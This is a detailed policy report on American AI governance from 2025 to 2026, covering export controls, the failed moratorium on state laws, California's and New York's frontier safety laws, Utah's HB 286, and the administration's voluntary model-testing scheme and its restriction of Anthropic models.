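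The companies were just as divided over chips. In his last days in office Biden had issued a "diffusion rule" capping the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, to stop the chips reaching China indirectly. Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep its structure but admit more countries to the group with easy access. Anthropic wanted a stricter rule, with a lower limit on purchases that needed no licence, as well as controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits on sales to China.

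Each request suited the company that made it. Google sells computing power abroad, and Anthropic had much to gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. These interests do not make the requests wrong. But companies cited the same Chinese threat to argue for fewer disclosures and for more testing, and for both looser and stricter chip rules, so the threat alone gives little guidance on which policy to choose.

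The administration sided with the chip sellers on the diffusion rule. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which one official called "ill-conceived and counterproductive," according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The semiconductor industry had fought the rule, while Anthropic had pressed for stronger controls, according to The Washington Times (2025). The rescission probably had a larger direct effect on what companies could lawfully do than any other federal change in these months, and it removed a restriction aimed at China.

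### The ten-year moratorium

OpenAI's and Google's request for relief from state law soon reached Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May. His witnesses were Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Cruz argued that America had come to dominate the internet because it regulated lightly in the 1990s while Europe did not, and that it should regulate AI lightly too. Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier, told him that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead. He also said that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very hard.

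Three days later, House Republicans published a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. They put it in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The clause contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

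The moratorium's supporters had a reasonable case. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. State legislators had introduced around a thousand AI bills that year, and a start-up cannot hire lawyers in all 50 states. Supporters added that Chinese developers did not face so many different sets of rules. But most of the state laws then in force dealt with faked sexual images, election deepfakes, automated hiring and similar matters. No state yet had a frontier safety statute in force, so the moratorium could not have freed the companies racing China from any existing safety requirements. It would have prevented future safety laws, including those that California, New York and Illinois went on to pass.

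The clause was so broad that it split Republicans. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and so did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri attacked the clause as a gift to technology companies, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Amodei broke with much of his industry in The New York Times, where he called a ten-year clause far too blunt and proposed that federal law require developers to publish their safety practices.

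The bill could pass by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Andrews recounts in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* how advocates for states' rights, AI safeguards and children's online safety combined against this version. On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. A law qualified for the exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics argued that this condition would let companies challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June.

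She then moved to strike the moratorium, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had clearly lost. Many of the 99 still favoured some form of preemption, but they would not defend a long ban on state laws with nothing federal in their place, and the prospect of losing to China did not change that. The one significant AI measure Congress enacted that spring, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, imposed a new duty on online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes.

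### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, three weeks after the vote, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Order 14179 had called for. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then the acting national security adviser, wrote in the introduction that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance" and had to win it, just as it had won the space race.

The deregulatory passages come first. They recommend that:

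- the White House ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and agencies then revise or repeal rules that do so unnecessarily;
- agencies with money for AI projects consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funds where its rules might make the spending less effective;
- the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work;
- the Federal Trade Commission review investigations begun under Biden, and try to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

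Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, called the funding proposal a "soft moratorium" because it used grants to pursue what the Senate had just refused to enact. Under the plan, Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that are not unduly restrictive, but the plan gives no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one. That evening, Trump called more bluntly for a "single federal standard".

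The plan also has substantial passages on safety, which summaries often leave out. One section acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to trick. Other sections recommend a network of facilities for testing AI in realistic settings, and plans for responding when AI systems fail.

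The plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI test frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers. It argues that because America leads the race, the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". By this argument, a country that is ahead in the race has more reason to test than one that is behind. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, welcomed the passages on interpretability, evaluation and standards.

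The plan also repeats a point that Jake Sullivan had made on Biden's behalf. It attributes the slow adoption of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some rules would help America adopt AI faster.

On biosecurity, the plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It does not recommend requiring AI developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents.

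The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the plan for addressing "conflicting state-level laws". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the plan's support for evaluations and security did not make up for its pressure on states or its attempt to police AI's truthfulness. He was referring partly to an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk. Lima-Strong found that the guide did not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change".

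The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the document as a set of nonbinding goals, so both its deregulatory and safety passages depended on what agencies did next. Trump put three parts of it into effect immediately by signing executive orders the same day. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one directed agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral, another sped up permits for data centres, and the third created a programme to sell American AI systems abroad. None of the orders dealt with frontier testing, interpretability or biosecurity.

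Chip policy was already moving away from the plan's text. The plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security, and recommends checking the location of chips to catch smuggling. In April, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, much as Anthropic had asked. In mid-July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

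## August 2025 to July 2026: the attempt to stop state AI laws

After the Senate's 99–1 vote, Congress still had not passed a general AI law, and the states kept writing their own. They enacted 145 in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState, cited by S&P Global. Only two of the laws signed that year put safety duties on frontier developers: California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 19 December. Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws eight days earlier.

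### What California and New York require

The two laws cover the same companies, since New York adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and, whenever they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models their own staff use.

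SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lets developers redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger national security. This partly addresses Google's complaint that disclosure would help America's adversaries. California also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger.

Both laws are milder than their sponsors first proposed. To meet opponents' objections, California's legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*. In New York, Hochul complained that the bill set broad duties "without adequate specificity". She and legislators agreed to bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She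 signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

### Order 14365 and what came of it

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that America was in a race "with adversaries" and that to win it AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected that state laws created 50 sets of rules, which start-ups would find especially hard to follow, that some forced ideological bias into models, and that some reached beyond the state's own borders. Only the first objection has much to do with a race, since the other two would apply just as much if America had no rivals. The order contains no estimate of how much any state law had slowed a developer.

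The order displaced no state law by itself. It gave instructions to federal officials, several of them with a deadline of 11 March 2026.

The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with a policy of minimal regulation. A court won't strike down a state law merely because it conflicts with a president's policy, so the task force needs another legal ground. Trump suggested that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations.

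The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law in April 2026, and its announcement mentioned neither argument. The target was a 2024 Colorado statute on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that the order singles out. The statute required companies that make or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgages, student admissions and hiring to disclose information about them and to prevent discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcome between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, added that "America's success in the AI race" depended on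 removing barriers of this kind.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's law on 14 May, before any court had ruled, and the new version was built around giving notice. The privacy group EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may well have hastened the rewrite, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes a wider retreat from laws on AI bias, which governors had already considered too hard on the industry. The case had no bearing on the safety laws of California and New York, since it concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

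The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosure in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure category could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both make developers publish information they might prefer to keep private.

The list was also supposed to determine which states lost broadband money. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion to extend broadband to places without it, and about half would be left over, partly because the administration had driven down construction costs. The order barred states with onerous AI laws from receiving their share of the remainder, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Democratic leaders on House committees called this a "blatantly unlawful" refusal to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*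 (2026) reported that an official at the agency running the programme had said the restriction would affect only "a handful of states".

Legislators could not tell which laws would put their states' funding at risk. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April whether the standard was not to legislate on AI at all. Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on best practices and avoid a patchwork. Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026) covers the exchange and adds that legislators in several states had reportedly dropped or slowed AI bills for fear of losing the money. If so, the threat had some effect before the department had named any state.

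The department missed the March deadline. In late June the agency's head promised guidance on about $20 billion "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the end of September states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their funds. The delay also held up money for states that had no AI laws to object to.

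The order's instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was the most directly relevant to laws like SB 53. The FCC had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, but its 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes the list. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's main preemption attempts, published on 29 November 2026, covers the order, a White House framework and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal. It mentions neither a published list nor an FCC proceeding.

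The FTC had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. On 1 July, nearly four months late, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed answer. The FTC (2026) reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it secretly skews a model's outputs towards an ideological aim, and that a state law pushing a company to do so is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, although Polis had signed the replacement (see Arnold & Porter, 2026) seven weeks earlier.

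Civil-liberties groups told the commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) and others argued in their comments that it would let a federal agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. The statement was still only a proposal in late November. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would do little to help a developer that objected to SB 53, which does not prescribe what a model's answers must contain.

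Trump's order told his advisers not to ask Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (except through general changes to permitting), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the request to Congress, not to the task force or the funding condition, though the White House also said it would not target state laws that protect children.

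### Utah's HB 286

A Republican's bill in Utah tested this assurance. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act in January 2026. It set thresholds almost exactly the same as California's, at least 10^26 operations for a frontier model and at least $500 million in yearly revenue for the developers with the main duties.

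The text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required those developers to:

- publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks and comply with it;
- publish a separate child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model;
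- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

Utah's definition of an incident was wider than California's. Even if nobody was hurt, it would have included theft of a model's parameters and a loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have had to report some of the break-ins by AI agents later that year, which California's law did not cover.

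A House committee approved the bill on 27 January by eight to none, with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). White House officials then began urging Fiefia to drop it. On 12 February they wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286, calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) obtained the letter and found no legal argument in it. A source told Axios that officials had suggested no changes, and that one had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

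The bill died in the House without a vote on passage. The House postponed debate ("circled" the bill) on 5 February and never resumed it. The Better Utah Institute's bill tracker shows that the House returned the bill to the Rules Committee on 3 March, and PRIA's *H.B. 286* (2026) dates the formal end to 6 March, when the House struck the clause that would have made it law. The postponement came a week before the letter, but probably after the White House had started calling, since Axios reported on 15 February that the conversations had gone on for two weeks. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* blames Washington for the bill's failure. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but doesn't rule out doubts among Utah's own legislators as a cause.

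Fiefia's bill copied most of California's law but added a second plan, a wider definition of an incident and higher fines. If every state did the same, developers would face the slowly diverging rules that the industry complains about. That was a better argument against the bill than the one the administration gave. But if divergence had been its main concern, the administration could have asked Fiefia to match California's law word for word. Instead it called the bill unfixable, which suggests that officials objected to any state regulating frontier developers, even if its rules matched another state's. Mintz (2026) contrasts the letter with the order's exemption for child safety, which is the subject of about half the bill.

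After opposing the White House, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary. He won by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5%, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he had attacked money from AI super PACs during the campaign. By late November he was a senator-elect.

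The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI safety and still win easily in that district, but not that he won because of it. Fiefia said that voters talked to him most about the cost of living, growth and protecting children online. McCay blamed his loss on petrol and grocery prices, and on his own bill to subsidise professional hockey in Salt Lake City. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), which interviewed both men, also reports that two other prominent Republican legislators lost that night, one of them after a backlash over a data centre. Fiefia did not reject the idea of a race with China, but he wanted to be sure that "we don't lose our children as we win this [AI arms] race".

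### How much of a patchwork there is

Complaints about the patchwork usually begin with the number of bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. MultiState counted 145 enacted, presumably because it defines an AI law differently. About one bill in nine passed on CCIA's count, so the number introduced greatly overstates how many laws companies have to obey. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills by June 2026 than in the previous year.

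Most of these laws regulate particular uses of AI rather than the training of frontier models. A company that sells hiring software in 20 states may well face a confusing set of rules, which is a fair argument for uniform rules on hiring software. It has less to do with beating China to the most capable models, because only three states have passed laws requiring safety plans from frontier developers.

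These frontier laws are also unusually alike. New York's legislators replaced their original text with one that repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident almost word for word. A developer could write one safety plan for both states, but in New York it would also have to register, report incidents faster and face fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation, compared with $1 million in California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the New York law closely tracks California's but diverges in a few important ways.

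The states also tried to limit duplication. Both laws allow officials to accept a federal incident report in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. SB 53 also overrides new rules from California's cities and counties on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The state laws could still diverge. New York's financial regulator, which will administer the RAISE Act, may add reporting requirements, and Illinois has since added yearly audits. Supporters of preemption also have a democratic objection, which Trump raised when he complained about states regulating beyond their borders. If every state copies California, legislators elected only by Californians have in effect written the national rule. This objection gets stronger as the state laws become more alike, so supporters can argue for preemption even if the laws differ little.

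CCIA produced the best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state AI laws. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting these laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive, and that the government would then collect more tax. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own assumptions and that no independent estimate supports them.

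Small changes in those assumptions would change the total a lot. The estimate also treats state AI laws as a group. A state law on lending decisions might lead a bank to delay using an AI system, but a safety plan on OpenAI's website seems unlikely to. The $600 billion figure is therefore very weak evidence of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs anyone.

### The return to Congress

Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, raised the more basic objection that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Defenders of the order can reply that Trump did not claim this authority in it. The order sent government lawyers to argue in court, and Trump presented all of its measures as temporary, until a national standard existed. But that means state laws remain in force in the meantime. SB 53 took effect on schedule, Hochul signed the amended RAISE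 Act three months after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law. The order seems to have had the most effect in states that were already hesitating.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the proposals that the order had called for. According to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), Kratsios and Sacks wrote the four-page National Policy Framework, which made 27 recommendations, and Sacks's term as special adviser expired days after its release. In it, they asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave oversight to existing agencies. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the laws to be preempted included those that regulate AI development, which would include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

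The framework is not binding. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists the framework's priorities as child safety, protection of communities, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and preemption. Catastrophic risk is not among them. EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. Two days before the framework's release, Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had led the vote to strike the moratorium, had published a draft called the "Trump America AI Act". It shared most of the framework's aims but differed on copyright and developers' liability.

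In June a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed to freeze state AI rules for three years but offered the states' defenders something in return. It would write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The draft also included audits and large fines for frontier developers, which made it a much more serious proposal than the ten-year moratorium.

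Prominent members of both parties still objected to it. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Five weeks later two House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state rules on frontier developers but not those that protect children.

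## January to August 2026: dangerous cyber abilities and a voluntary testing scheme

While White House officials were trying to stop states from regulating frontier developers, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, applied the race argument to the military's use of AI. On 9 January 2026 he sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He also ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

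Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and ordered a board to meet monthly that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo refers to adversaries but does not name China.

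Hegseth's reasoning is most persuasive in wartime, when an imperfect tool may be better than none. But he gave no estimate of either risk, and a weapon that acts in ways its users did not intend can hurt their own side. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department would measure success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology works. This is slightly unfair because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". His directive was also about the risks a buyer should take with its own equipment, so a person could agree with it and still want developers to test their models before selling them to the public.

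The memo required new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own account, had been the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, one court permanently blocked a designation, but an appeals court upheld another that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

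### Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

That spring Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, from public release because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Such a model can search software for flaws and work out how to exploit them. Defenders can use it to repair weaknesses in the systems of a bank or a power grid, and attackers can use it to break in, so it matters a great deal who gets access first. The government also runs a lot of vulnerable software.

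Many officials had dismissed warnings about such abilities. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that David Sacks had mocked a "doomer industrial complex". Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that a draft executive order leaked in late 2025 called AI's catastrophic potential a "purely speculative suspicion". Its author worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House and now attaches a disclaimer that the views are not OpenAI's. Mythos made the officials' position hard to defend, and by June even Sacks was comparing it to a cyber weapon. Because an American company had built Mythos, staying ahead of China would not remove the danger. The Action Plan had already argued that the leading country would meet the dangers of new models first.

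On 4 May The New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order to give the government early access to new models. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review but might not be able to block a release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a scheme the companies helped to design would not be independent.

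In early May, Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, went further than the reported plan and said models should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by the blog stephenvantran (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective, so Hassett was describing a licensing system for AI models.

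Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after phone calls from Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and from other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Lawfare reports that the loudest public objection was that this would slow American developers in the race with China. Critics also worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, and Lawfare considers that concern more revealing legally.

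### What Trump signed on 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls the order a scaled-back version of the May draft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a testing scheme.

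The scheme begins with a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that wants to take part can then:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
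- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected organisations, and the public may have to wait longer.

A developer can work out for itself whether it has used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in state law, but it cannot check its model against this definition's classified threshold. The NSA's test is arguably better aimed, since it measures a dangerous ability directly instead of guessing at it from computing power. It is also much narrower, and would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

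Trump gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency at Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, would only be consulted. According to Hyperdimensional, officials had hired a new CAISI director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic and fired him within days, and the rest of the staff had reportedly spent much of the period after Mythos under orders to stop work.

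Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft contained the same prohibition. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

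The clause conceded little, because Trump probably had no power to create a licence by order. Just Security argues that he would have needed an existing statute, which he did not cite, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would otherwise have stopped him. Opponents of licensing were more worried that, as one assessment in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* puts it, the order prepared the infrastructure for a licensing regime whose details the public would not be allowed to see. The same assessment calls the cut from 90 days to 30 a very small concession. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes with approval that a compulsory scheme would need a government test for dangerous abilities and that Trump had ordered one.

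### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials restricted two Anthropic models before the scheme was in place. By June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June the office of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a national security directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked all users. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article generally sympathetic to Sacks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

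Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. The article calls the decision arbitrary because officials had not used a formal test or an agreed threshold. It adds that, given the Pentagon dispute, outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on a real danger or punishing a company they disliked. The quick reversal does not settle that question, since officials might have lifted the controls either because Anthropic had fixed a fault or because they had made their point.

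The legal basis was doubtful too. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this is a strained way to restrict a chatbot, because its answers do not exist until somebody asks for them and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered a model's trained parameters was part of Biden's diffusion rule, which Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

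The directive was partly consistent with the race argument, since officials who restrict chips to keep a rival from building dangerous systems might well restrict a finished system for the same reason. But they had also promised to get the world using American AI, and the episode gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. By August the British government was assessing the cost of losing access to American models, partly because of the June action, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

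OpenAI was next, two weeks after Anthropic. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought officials were overreacting to risks they should have seen coming. He told Politico, as PYMNTS reports, that officials had hired no experts because they had been dismissive of the risks, and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

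Khan had served in a rival administration, but Hyperdimensional, written by someone who had served in this one, was just as critical. It argued that officials did not know what a company would have to do to satisfy them, so they would refuse every request for a general release. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 was back within days. Hyperdimensional still agreed with the administration that something had to be done, and blamed officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year playing down the risks.

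### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concluded that month that the framework was voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, also described it as a licensing system in practice. Conner found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

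The last of Conner's questions matters to allies such as Britain, whose own institute for testing frontier models depends on companies being free to hand them over.

The GPT-5.6 release came close to licensing, because the government vetted the first customers and OpenAI held the model back from everyone else. The action against Anthropic was more like a product recall, since the models were already on sale. Defenders of the administration can point out that both episodes were improvised responses to an unfamiliar danger before the framework was finished, and that no law penalises a company for declining to take part.

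But officials have other ways of penalising a company. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. This threat makes the testing scheme less than fully voluntary. A company could challenge an export control order in court, but it might hesitate to sue officials whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

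Cato, a free-market think tank, also objects that no published thresholds define when a company has broken its commitments, and that a future administration could use the same discretion against a model it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. A statutory licence would at least have written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, so someone opposed to all licensing could still prefer one to this arrangement. The best argument for secrecy, that publishing the NSA's tests could show adversaries which abilities to look for, might justify classifying the test questions, but it is hard to see why it would justify hiding which kinds of model are covered or how long a review takes.

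Axios reported in July that administration officials publicly opposed anything like an "FDA for AI" but privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

### An FDA, an FAA or a DMV

Sacks had argued publicly against a regulator on 8 June, four days before the directive against Anthropic. "If you try to have an FDA for AI", he said on the Fox Business programme "Kudlow", "then I think we could lose this AI race to China". He put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that every month counted (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). On 13 June he nevertheless defended the directive, which had just taken a leading American model off the market, and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". The positions are compatible if one thinks that an occasional emergency order does less harm than a permanent agency. But companies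 can plan around an agency's known timetable, and they could not have planned for the directive.

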